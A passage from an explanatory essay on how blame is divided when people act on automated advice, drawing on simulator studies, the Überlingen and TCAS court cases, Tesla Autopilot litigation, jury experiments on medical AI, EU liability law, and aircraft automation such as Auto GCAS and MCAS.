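Researchers have begun trying to measure meaningful human control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with a car that partly steered itself. On each automated run, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. Drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation were pulling the steering wheel against each other. The study measured whether drivers felt in control, which is not the same as being in control. All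 the drivers came from or through one university, and George and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### An experiment with a drone

The difference between feeling and fact also affects the most direct experiment on restricted choice and responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people recruited online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into trouble, for instance in bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

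Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available to the participant or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

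| Measure | One option, compared with two, four or six | Two, four and six options compared |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | Lower | No significant difference |
| Correct decisions in the first nine videos | More | No significant difference |
| Time to decide | Shorter | No significant difference |

People with one option also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. The abstract reports no change in the AI's responsibility, but the detailed results show a significant difference between one option and six. Participants rarely used their right to refuse, rejecting every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

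A companion paper, *Give Me a Choice* (2024), reports that people with a choice also found the task more meaningful, increasingly so as it went on. Restricting people to one option improved accuracy because the AI was nearly always right. With a less reliable AI, the same design could force people into mistakes.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing the user's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The tenth video makes this conclusion harder to accept. It showed a crash that nobody could have prevented, yet people who had two, four or six options felt more responsible for it than people who had one, perhaps because they assumed another button would have worked. They felt more responsible when they appeared to have a choice, even though no option could have saved the drone.

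An observer, such as an accident investigator, may judge a person's responsibility differently from how that person does. Douer and Meyer (2020) examined this possibility in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studying pairs in which one person worked with an automated aid and the other watched.

Feelings of responsibility are still worth studying, because they may affect how carefully people work. Cummings (2006) warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision support could weaken users' sense of moral agency, especially if they come to see the interface as a legitimate authority. But a designer who tried to restore that sense by adding options could easily add useless ones. Faas and colleagues call these pseudo-choices and argue that they should not count as human oversight. If Brandt's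 program had asked him to choose between two airports, both beside closed cardiac units, he would probably have felt more responsible for the death without being any more able to prevent it.

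## How courts and juries have divided the blame

Courts dealing with accidents usually decide something narrower than who deserves blame. A criminal court decides whether a particular person was careless enough to punish, while a court hearing a claim against a manufacturer decides whether its product was defective. The Überlingen collision, which killed all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing, led to both kinds of case, and the courts reached different conclusions about who had caused the deaths.

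### Managers in Switzerland and controllers in Japan

The Zurich controller never stood trial, because a relative of some of the victims killed him in February 2004. In August 2006, Swiss prosecutors charged eight employees of Skyguide, his employer, with negligent homicide and negligently disrupting public transport. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012), a presentation by two EUROCONTROL staff, reports that the district court in Bülach convicted three managers in September 2007 and gave each a one-year suspended sentence. The court gave a fourth employee a suspended fine and acquitted the other four, and nobody appealed.

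The judges found no intention to cause harm, but noted that the convicted employees could have corrected known safety problems and had not. Starrantino and Finocchiaro see the case as part of a shift in criminal blame from the people closest to an accident to those who run the organisation. One judgment is weak evidence of a shift, though, and prosecutors might have charged the controller too if he had lived.

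Japanese courts convicted two air traffic controllers over the near-collision of 2001. Prosecutors charged the trainee who had confused the two flights and the supervisor who had not corrected the mistake. They did not charge the captain of Flight 907, who had descended against a climb RA. The Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers in 2006, but the Tokyo High Court convicted them of professional negligence causing injury in 2008. The trainee received a suspended sentence of 12 months and the supervisor one of 18 months. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions in October 2010, with one judge dissenting.

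One argument for the controllers was that the captain would have avoided the other aircraft if he had obeyed his RA. The Supreme Court answered that the mistaken instruction had strongly influenced him, so his choice to follow it did not break the chain of causation. This reasoning is convincing because crews were used to obeying controllers, and the rules of the time did not clearly tell them to put the RA first.

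The benefit of the punishment is harder to see. Anyone who talks to a dozen aircraft at once will occasionally use the wrong call sign. The threat of prison is unlikely to prevent that, and it may make controllers less willing to report their own mistakes. The Swiss managers had months or years to fix the problems they knew about, so punishing them gives other managers a reason to act sooner.

### The families' case against the makers of TCAS

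Relatives of 30 people who died on the Tupolev also sued Honeywell and Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS), the American companies that made the TCAS units in both aircraft. They first sued in the United States, but in 2005 a federal judge in New Jersey decided that Spain was a more suitable place for the case. The families were already suing the Tupolev's airline there, and most of the witnesses were in Europe.

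*Accidentes aéreos y forum non conveniens* (Hernández Rodríguez, 2012) explains that foreign victims of air accidents often lose access to American courts in this way, and that the law a foreign court applies may be more favorable to American companies. In this case, however, the Spanish courts applied a 1973 treaty on product liability that selected the law of the companies' home states. A court in Barcelona therefore had to judge Honeywell under New Jersey law and ACSS under Arizona law.

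The families alleged three defects:

- **No reversal.** The system's specifications required it to reverse its RAs in certain conditions when one aircraft was not complying. The families argued that those conditions had occurred, but the Boeing's RA never changed from a descent to a climb.
- **Outdated software.** The makers had known since 1995 of a weakness in the way TCAS II decided on reversals. An update called CP 112 would have corrected it, but neither aircraft had it.
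- **An unclear guide.** The makers' guide for pilots did not state clearly enough that an RA takes priority over a controller's instruction.

Three Spanish courts ruled on these claims. *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2015) sets out which defects each court accepted. The last ruling, the Spanish Supreme Court's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015), also lists the damages awarded in the two earlier rulings.

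| | Trial court, 2010 | Appeal court, 2012 | Supreme Court, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | Not proven | Accepted | Accepted |
| Outdated software | Not proven | Accepted | Rejected |
| Unclear guide | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Others who contributed | Swiss control centre and Tupolev crew | None | Swiss control centre |
| Total damages | $10.5 million | About $66 million | About $42 million |

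The last two totals are sums of the individual awards. Starrantino and Finocchiaro give $66.5 million for 2012. Neither total includes Honeywell's out-of-court settlements with families.

The trial court found that the guide had contributed to the Tupolev crew's mistake. That finding is reasonable given the guide's ambiguous wording, but a clearer guide might not have prevented the collision, because the Tupolev's own flight manual also gave the controller priority. The court awarded an average of about $349,000 per victim, whereas the families had asked for as much as $19 million in a typical case.

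The appeal court accepted all three defects and held the two companies entirely liable. It set damages at $3 million for most victims, half from each company. This went too far in the other direction, because failures at the Zurich control centre clearly helped cause the collision, whatever was wrong with TCAS.

### Why the Supreme Court accepted two defects and rejected one

Honeywell and ACSS argued that TCAS had not endangered anyone. They said the two aircraft were already on course to collide and that, at worst, the equipment had failed to help. The Tribunal Supremo rejected this argument. If a defect stops a safety product from preventing harm, the manufacturer can be liable even if someone else created the danger. Without this rule, the makers of alarms and warning systems could hardly ever be liable, because they don't create the dangers their products warn about.

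The companies had more success arguing that they had followed the rules. A manufacturer of certified aviation equipment must build the design the regulator approved, and the FAA had not yet approved a TCAS containing the CP 112 update. The court therefore removed the finding of a design defect. But it did not accept the approved design as an excuse for equipment that failed to reverse an RA when its specifications required it to, or for an unclear guide.

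*Risk Regulation Through Liability Allocation*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, identifies a gap that this defence can leave. The bodies that write standards and certify equipment are responsible for important design choices, but victims may be unable to hold them liable. One example is the altitude below which TCAS II issues no RAs, which helped determine what happened over the Potomac. A manufacturer could not have lowered that altitude without a change to the approved design.

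### One product under two state laws

Honeywell and ACSS were sued over the same product and the same collision, but the Supreme Court halved only ACSS's damages. In Arizona, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, and a court can assign a share to someone who is not a defendant if the defendant has given notice that it blames that party. ACSS had blamed Skyguide, the Swiss control centre, in its first reply to the families. In New Jersey, a court can divide fault only among the parties to the case, and Skyguide was not a defendant in Barcelona.

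For a typical victim, the calculation went as follows:

| | Honeywell | ACSS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal court, 2012 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Supreme Court, 2015 | $1.5 million | $0.75 million | $2.25 million |

The court made the reduction because it found the control centre and the manufacturers equally at fault. It reasoned that each was supposed to prevent collisions and that either could have prevented this one by working properly. Equal shares are a sensible but rough estimate. The trial court had put ACSS's share at 20 per cent, and the Supreme Court's method gave it 25 per cent.

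The Supreme Court assigned no share of the blame to the Tupolev's crew, although the German investigators had listed their descent against a resolution advisory (RA) to climb as an immediate cause. That decision is easier to defend if the crew's mistake resulted from what the controller and the manuals had told them. But the copilot twice pointed out the RA, so the crew had more reason to reconsider than an operator who hears only wrong advice.

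### The Washington collision in court

On 17 December 2025, less than a year after the collision over the Potomac, the US government admitted liability. According to Republic World's *United States Admits Liability in Fatal Helicopter Crash With American Airlines Jet* (2025), the government said in a court filing that it had owed the victims a duty of care and had breached it, "thereby proximately causing the tragic accident". It admitted that the Army's pilots had failed to keep a proper lookout and that the FAA's controller had not complied with an FAA order. It also maintained that others had contributed, and that the airliner's pilots had failed to "see and avoid" the helicopter.

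The rules support that last claim better than the evidence does. Pilots do have a duty to look out for other aircraft, but this crew's only warning was late and vague. A court that gave them a large share of the fault would be holding them to a duty they had almost no means of fulfilling.

The reported admission concentrates on what the controller and the pilots did that night, while the NTSB's statement of probable cause puts the FAA's placement of the helicopter route first. One possible reason is that American law shields the government from claims over many policy decisions, but not from claims that an employee broke a specific procedure. A lawsuit can therefore draw attention to the operator's actions even when an organisation is paying.

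American Airlines, whose subsidiary PSA operated the flight, asked the court to dismiss the claims against it. The airline argued that the families could not show it had violated any federal standard, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge on D.C. mid-air crash cases tells lawyers to shut up*. The families' lawyers blamed the airline for overloading its schedule at a complicated airport. Judge Ana Reyes, who is handling the combined cases, set a hearing on the motions to dismiss for 27 February 2026.

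In August 2026, American and PSA settled with the government over how to divide the costs. *Feds Settle American Airlines Claims Over DC Midair Collision* (Chiem, 2026) reported that they had wanted the government to share or cover anything they might have to pay. The settlement did not decide the families' claims. In claims against the government, a judge, not a jury, would decide how much to award, and federal law does not allow punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

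### A car that steered and braked

A jury in Miami had to divide blame between a driver and Tesla, whose Autopilot system did much more than advise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers, brakes and keeps a set speed, but Tesla tells drivers to supervise it and be ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

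McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic braking, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025, the jury put 33 per cent of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee.

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
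| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

The amounts come from Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The compensation is Tesla's one-third share of a total of about $129 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it.

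Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending in August. The Chamber, which represents businesses, wants the court to reject any duty on carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they asked the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation if it upholds the finding of liability. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

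The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the $200 million award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages describe how much each party contributed to the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. A company could contribute a third of the cause through an honest mistake or through deliberate disregard for safety, and only the second would justify punishment. The foundation's claim that Tesla did nothing reprehensible is a stronger argument, and the appeals court can assess it from the evidence.

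McGee, the driver, received about two-thirds of the blame even though the car was steering itself. A person supervising a system that acts on its own can therefore still bear most of the responsibility. The instruction to supervise did not fully protect Tesla either. Unlike the captain in the invented diversion, who had no way of learning that the cardiac unit was closed, McGee only had to look at the road.

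### Jurors and doctors who reject AI advice

Few cases about medical AI have reached a jury, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer showed 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care to a doctor, who either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every story.

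When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Participants seem to have considered both whether the care was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI's advice. A doctor who rejects non-standard advice may therefore get less credit for caution than they expect.

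*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment. Participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either bleeding in the brain or cancer. In some versions, an AI system had examined the same scan and had either found the problem or missed it too.

| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
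|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had found the problem, but not significantly more leniently when the AI had missed it. This difference is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who overrules a correct warning has ignored evidence that a colleague without AI never had. But the participants knew how the case had ended, while the radiologist saw only a warning that might have been one of many false ones.

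Participants were more lenient when the researchers told them how often the AI made mistakes, especially in the brain bleed case. This suggests that a defendant's lawyer should tell the jury the system's false alarm rate. That rate would have mattered in a case about the Washington tower's conflict alert, which usually needed no action.

If real juries behave like this, doctors have a reason to follow AI warnings they think are wrong, because an unnecessary follow-up scan is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. This is the double bind that Woods described, except that the pressure comes from juries rather than employers. The experiments probably exaggerate the effect somewhat, since people reading a short story online do not hear expert witnesses or argue with other jurors, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

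### When a score counts as the decision

European courts have also considered whether advice can be so influential that it counts as the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender rejected a loan applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision.

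EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. If the score was only advice, the restriction did not apply to SCHUFA. On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with low scores.

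The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would have had no duty to explain. The ruling places that duty on SCHUFA.

The ruling concerns decisions about people based on their personal data, so it would not apply to the hypothetical airline that required its captains to use the top-ranked airport. Its reasoning still fits that case, because the ranking determined where the aircraft went even though a captain turned it. The ruling also leaves open how strong the reliance has to be. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, but it is less obvious whether a lender does if it refuses 60 per cent of such applicants after looking at their bank statements.

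### Advice from software as a product

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without requiring victims to prove carelessness. In a 2017 conference paper, *Autonomous Systems in Aviation*, Emanuilov concluded that these rules probably covered software built into a machine, but was less certain that they covered software provided as an online service.

A new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, removes that doubt. It covers software, including AI, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier products.

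Information on its own is still not a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer of advisory software might make the same argument, but it should be harder to win because the software calculates its advice, and the directive treats the calculation as part of the product. The directive also covers some data services that a product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system.

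Several of its rules limit what a developer can gain by calling a system advisory:

- When a product's purpose is to prevent harm, a court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose in deciding whether it is defective. This resembles the Spanish court's reasoning about TCAS.
- Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A sentence in the manual telling users to check everything is therefore not a complete defence.
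- A manufacturer's liability to a victim does not fall because a third party, such as a pilot or doctor, also made a mistake. It can fall if the victim was at fault.
- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one when the victim shows that it is likely.

The third rule would have changed the result for ACSS, which paid less because the Swiss control centre shared the blame. Under EU law, a manufacturer in its position would owe the families the full amount and could then try to recover part of it from the control centre. Manufacturers can still avoid liability if complying with legal requirements caused the defect, so the gap around standard-setters and certifiers remains.

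The family of the passenger in the invented diversion would have a reasonable but uncertain case under these rules. The program worked as its developers intended, but Emanuilov cites an opinion by an adviser to the Court of Justice that a product can be defective without any internal fault if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The family could argue that a program for medical emergencies should have information on whether a hospital can treat the patient, or at least show when it lacks that information. The developer could reply that no one keeps a reliable worldwide record of which departments are open. That would be a good answer to the first demand, but the program would not need such a record to show that the information is missing.

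## Giving the system authority, and other ways to realign responsibility

Courts divide blame after someone is harmed, but designers and regulators can change beforehand how decisions are made and who is responsible for them, so that whoever is held responsible could have made a better decision. They can let the system act by itself, make its advice less forceful, show the operator what the advice leaves out, or hold an organisation accountable instead of the operator.

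| Remedy | Who acts | Who has the missing fact | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the system act | The system | Nobody, unless its sensors or data supply it | Mainly the organisation that built or runs it, though the pilot's legal duty stays until the rules change |
| Weaken the advice | The operator | The operator, if anyone | The operator |
| Show the limits | The operator | Nobody at first, but the operator knows to look for it | The operator for ignoring a clear limit, the developer for hiding one |
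| Move accountability | The operator or the system | Whoever can most easily obtain it | The organisation responsible for obtaining it |

None of these measures supplies a missing fact by itself, but showing the limits and moving accountability at least give somebody a reason to look for it.

### Taking over at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have fainted under high g-forces. Air Force Magazine attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this general kind. Engineers put six warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change.

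*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons why warnings were not enough. False alarms reduced pilots' trust in the warnings, and a pilot who was unconscious or disoriented could not respond. Even a capable pilot might not recognise the warning, or might fly the escape manoeuvre badly.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in September 2014, takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the system uses GPS and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map and constantly calculates the path a recovery would take. If that path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

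The designers had to decide how long the system should wait. Test pilots flew towards terrain at various angles and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Auto GCAS waits longer, until only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too little for a pilot to recover unaided but enough for a computer.

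Waiting also helps the system infer whether the pilot is alert, which it cannot sense directly. Suppose pilots dive towards the ground 10,000 times and faint in one of those dives. Five seconds before the last chance to recover, all the dives look alike, so a system that acted then would interfere needlessly in 9,999 dives to save one pilot. With half a second left, nearly every alert pilot has already pulled up, so if the aircraft is still diving, something is probably wrong with the pilot.

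The designers ranked three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision is the system's whole purpose, but it comes last because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and they would soon do so if it interrupted their missions. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the ranking also means that the system does nothing if it cannot confirm that the danger is real or that acting would make things safer.

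Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The count is the manufacturer's own, and some of those pilots might have recovered without the system. The evidence is much stronger for two pilots who fainted over a training range in Nevada. Popular Science reports that the system took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up. Another warning system would not have helped them, because they were unconscious when Auto GCAS took over.

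Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because it pulled up the way they had been trained to, and because two arrows on the display moved together as a takeover approached. But the arrows also show pilots how close they can get to the ground. Pilots who expected the system to save them might fly more aggressively, which would offset some of the safety it adds.

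Auto GCAS could also pull an aircraft up into the path of another one. The Air Force's early tests of a companion system for avoiding other aircraft used radio links between aircraft and a choice of nine escape manoeuvres. The ground is easier to avoid because it doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance. If a map error caused a needless pull-up, blaming the pilot would make little sense, because the pilot would have had less than a second to intervene.

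### Autopilots that fly an RA, and aircraft that land themselves

Airbus has applied the same remedy to collision avoidance between airliners. On the A380 from 2009, and later on other models, the autopilot can fly a resolution advisory (RA) while the pilots monitor it. When a pilot flies by hand, a guidance symbol on the main display shows how far to raise or lower the nose. This should prevent many of the late and weak responses that were common in the European radar data.

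An RA is a good candidate for automation because the rules already leave the pilot very little choice, and because the two TCAS units exchange information that neither crew has. But exceptions now work differently. A pilot who believes the RA would cause a stall must notice this and disconnect the autopilot, whereas before the pilot could simply not follow the RA. The automation also does nothing when TCAS issues no RA, so it would not have helped the airliner over the Potomac.

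Another Airbus function helps prevent unnecessary level-off RAs. If a traffic advisory (TA) comes shortly before the aircraft levels off, the autopilot slows the climb. It can do this because the pilots have entered the assigned altitude. The designers supplied this context, which TCAS lacks, instead of asking a pilot to make up for its absence.

Emergency autoland goes further by making the whole series of decisions a captain would normally make. Garmin's version, for small aircraft, starts when someone presses a button or the system infers that the pilot cannot fly. It picks an airport based on runway, weather, terrain and fuel, then announces its plan by radio and lands.

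It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, sent controllers a recorded message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft near Denver. The company that ran the flight said that both pilots had been conscious, had put on oxygen masks, and had chosen to leave the system on because of the cloud, ice and mountains.

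The system was therefore wrong about the pilots, though this did no harm, and they remained responsible because they could have taken over. If they had been unconscious, there would have been nobody on board to hold responsible. Autoland would also be no better than the program in the invented diversion at finding an open cardiac unit. But when Autoland is used, there is often nobody on board who could land the aircraft, so almost any suitable runway is a good choice.

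### The authority to act on a false reading

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a system has authority but lacks crucial information. Its engines were large and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

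On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, until the aircraft dived into the sea. A false reading led to a similar crash in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

On both flights, the second sensor was working and could have shown that the first was wrong, but Boeing had not designed MCAS to compare the two. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, so it rated this failure in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. Developers of advisory systems use the same argument to justify a lower standard, but MCAS acted by itself, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

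*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) cites the crashes as evidence that people must always be able to take full control of automation, since they will be responsible for the outcome. This is sensible, but an override is not enough. The pilots could cut the power to the stabiliser with two switches. The crew in Ethiopia did so, but at their speed the force of the air made the stabiliser too hard to move back by hand.

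Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. These changes bring it closer to Auto GCAS, which puts avoiding harm ahead of completing its task. They also suggest that it is reasonable to give a system authority only if any wrong action it takes for lack of information would be brief, mild or easy to undo.

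### Giving weaker advice

Designers can instead leave more of the decision to the operator. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by assertiveness and recommend no more of it than the task needs. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the invented diversion program.

| Assertiveness | What a diversion program would do |
|---|---|
| Displaying | List every airport in range, in alphabetical order |
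| Highlighting | Mark the airports that have a hospital nearby |
| Recommending | Rank the airports, or hide those it rates as unsuitable |
| Interrupting | Make the captain acknowledge the ranking before doing anything else |
| Hard stop | Refuse to load another airport until the captain enters a reason |
| Takeover | Turn the aircraft towards the top-ranked airport |

Hiding airports that the program rates as unsuitable counts as recommending, because the program has already selected which options the captain sees. The shortened list can look neutral even when it leaves out the best airport.

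The experiment with icing displays gives some support to weaker advice, because pilots coped better with a wrong diagnosis than with a wrong command. But weaker advice takes longer to use. A crew that receives an RA has no time to study a diagram of the other aircraft's path, and two crews who studied it might both decide to climb.

A critiquing system keeps some of the benefit of a recommendation but still leaves the operator to think first. The operator makes a plan, and the program comments only if it finds a fault. Guerlain and colleagues tested this in 1999 with technologists who identify antibodies in blood samples, a task that involves ruling out candidates one at a time. The program monitored their work and flagged steps that appeared wrong and checks they had skipped. Technologists who received this criticism made fewer errors than a group using the same program with the criticism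 switched off.

This approach could have helped the pilots who accepted a route between two thunderstorms. They would have drawn their own route first, and the computer could still have caught a mistake in fuel or timing. However, a critiquing program can detect only the faults its designers built it to detect. If the captain in the invented diversion had chosen the airport beside the closed cardiac unit, the program would not have flagged the problem, and he could easily have taken the lack of a warning for approval.

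Weaker advice also makes the operator responsible for more of the decision, even when the operator is too busy to make it well. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that overloaded people will be held responsible for automated actions they cannot control. They based their recommendations on 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners, but acknowledge that the recommendations still need testing in practice.

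### Showing what the advice leaves out

A system can give the same advice and also show what went into it. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that a display distinguish between data that both the people and the automation have, data that only one has, and data that neither has.

| Who has the data | Example from the invented diversion |
|---|---|
| Captain and program | Weather at each airport |
| Program only | Exact flying time to every airport in range |
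| Captain and crew only | How ill the passenger looks |
| Nobody on board | Whether the cardiac unit is open |

The last row is the most valuable. It is also the hardest to fill in, because the designer has to realise that the fact matters. A line reading "Hospital departments: not checked" would have warned Captain Brandt. With his radio link to the airline down, he might still have been unable to find out, but he could have asked a controller to telephone the hospital or chosen a city with several hospitals.

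The evidence for such notices is indirect. Pilots stalled less often when an icing display showed the system's confidence in its current diagnosis, which suggests that people can use information about limits when it changes with the situation. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help Skitka's students, and a permanent list of everything the program ignores would probably fail in the same way. The notice about hospital departments should therefore appear when a passenger has chest pain, but not when there is a fuel leak.

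Developers can also make the system withhold advice in conditions where they have not tested it. Whether this helps depends on how well they can identify those conditions. In the earlier example, a machine was right in 950 of 1,000 decisions, and an operator using it made 54 errors. The same operator working alone was right 90 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if the machine gives no advice in 100 of the 1,000 cases.

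| Cases without advice | Errors in cases with advice | Errors in cases without advice | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| 100 chosen at random | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| 100 that include 30 of the machine's 50 mistakes | 32 | 10 | 42 |

Withholding advice at random makes matters worse because the operator loses mostly good advice. The total would fall only if the 100 cases included at least 12 of the machine's 50 mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the operator can still do the job unaided. An operator who has relied on the machine for years may be out of practice, and the cases without advice are likely to be the unusual ones.

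The operator has to know when the system is withholding advice. The crew of the airliner over the Potomac were too low to receive a resolution advisory (RA). If their traffic advisory had included "no RA available", they would have known not to wait for further instructions, although it would not have shown them the helicopter.

Developers may use notices to protect themselves. A company could list 200 things that its program does not consider and then blame the captain for failing to check one of them. The new EU rule that a warning cannot make a defective product safe should discourage this. A fairer test would be whether the operator received the notice when it mattered and could realistically respond.

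### Making an organisation accountable

If neither the system nor the operator can get the missing fact, someone else may be able to. NASA researchers have worked out in some detail who should be responsible when aircraft automatically keep themselves apart, without a pilot or controller as a backup.

Lacher and colleagues would make the company that runs the flight answerable to the regulator. Firms that supply that company with essential information, such as traffic data, could be answerable to both the company and the regulator. Companies would also have informal obligations to one another, because an aircraft that did not follow the shared rules would force others to compensate.

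Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, propose that the regulator approve each company's system for a minimum separation between aircraft, in distance or time, based on how well the whole system performs. If an aircraft approved for two miles met one approved for three, they would have to stay at least three miles apart. A better system would qualify for a smaller separation and could use busy airspace more efficiently, so companies would have a commercial reason to improve safety. Early users could start with large separations while the regulator gathered evidence.

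Lacher and colleagues object to shared accountability. They argue that if two parties seem to share it, the task has not been divided finely enough, and that this can lead to safety gaps or scapegoating. Accountability in aircraft maintenance is already divided. A mechanic answers for the repair, the airline for hiring and training qualified staff, and the pilot, who is not expected to take the engine apart, for checking that a licensed mechanic has signed the logbook.

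The same method would divide responsibility better in the invented diversion. The developer could answer for stating which facts the program leaves out, the airline for giving captains a way to get them, and the captain for using the information available. Adeyemi would answer for not calling the medical service, but Brandt would not answer for a gap that nobody had told him about. This fits another principle in the NASA paper, that people should be accountable where they could have affected the outcome.

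A committee at the standards body ASTM had considered similar questions two years earlier. ASTM International (2023) described its white paper, *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, as exploring shared responsibility and accountability between manufacturers and the companies that use their aircraft. Blanks, Cook and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself. They ask whether the maker or the user should answer for decisions by automation, and find it logical that the user should, much as an airline remains accountable for maintenance it pays another firm to do. The user buys the system, configures it and writes the procedures.

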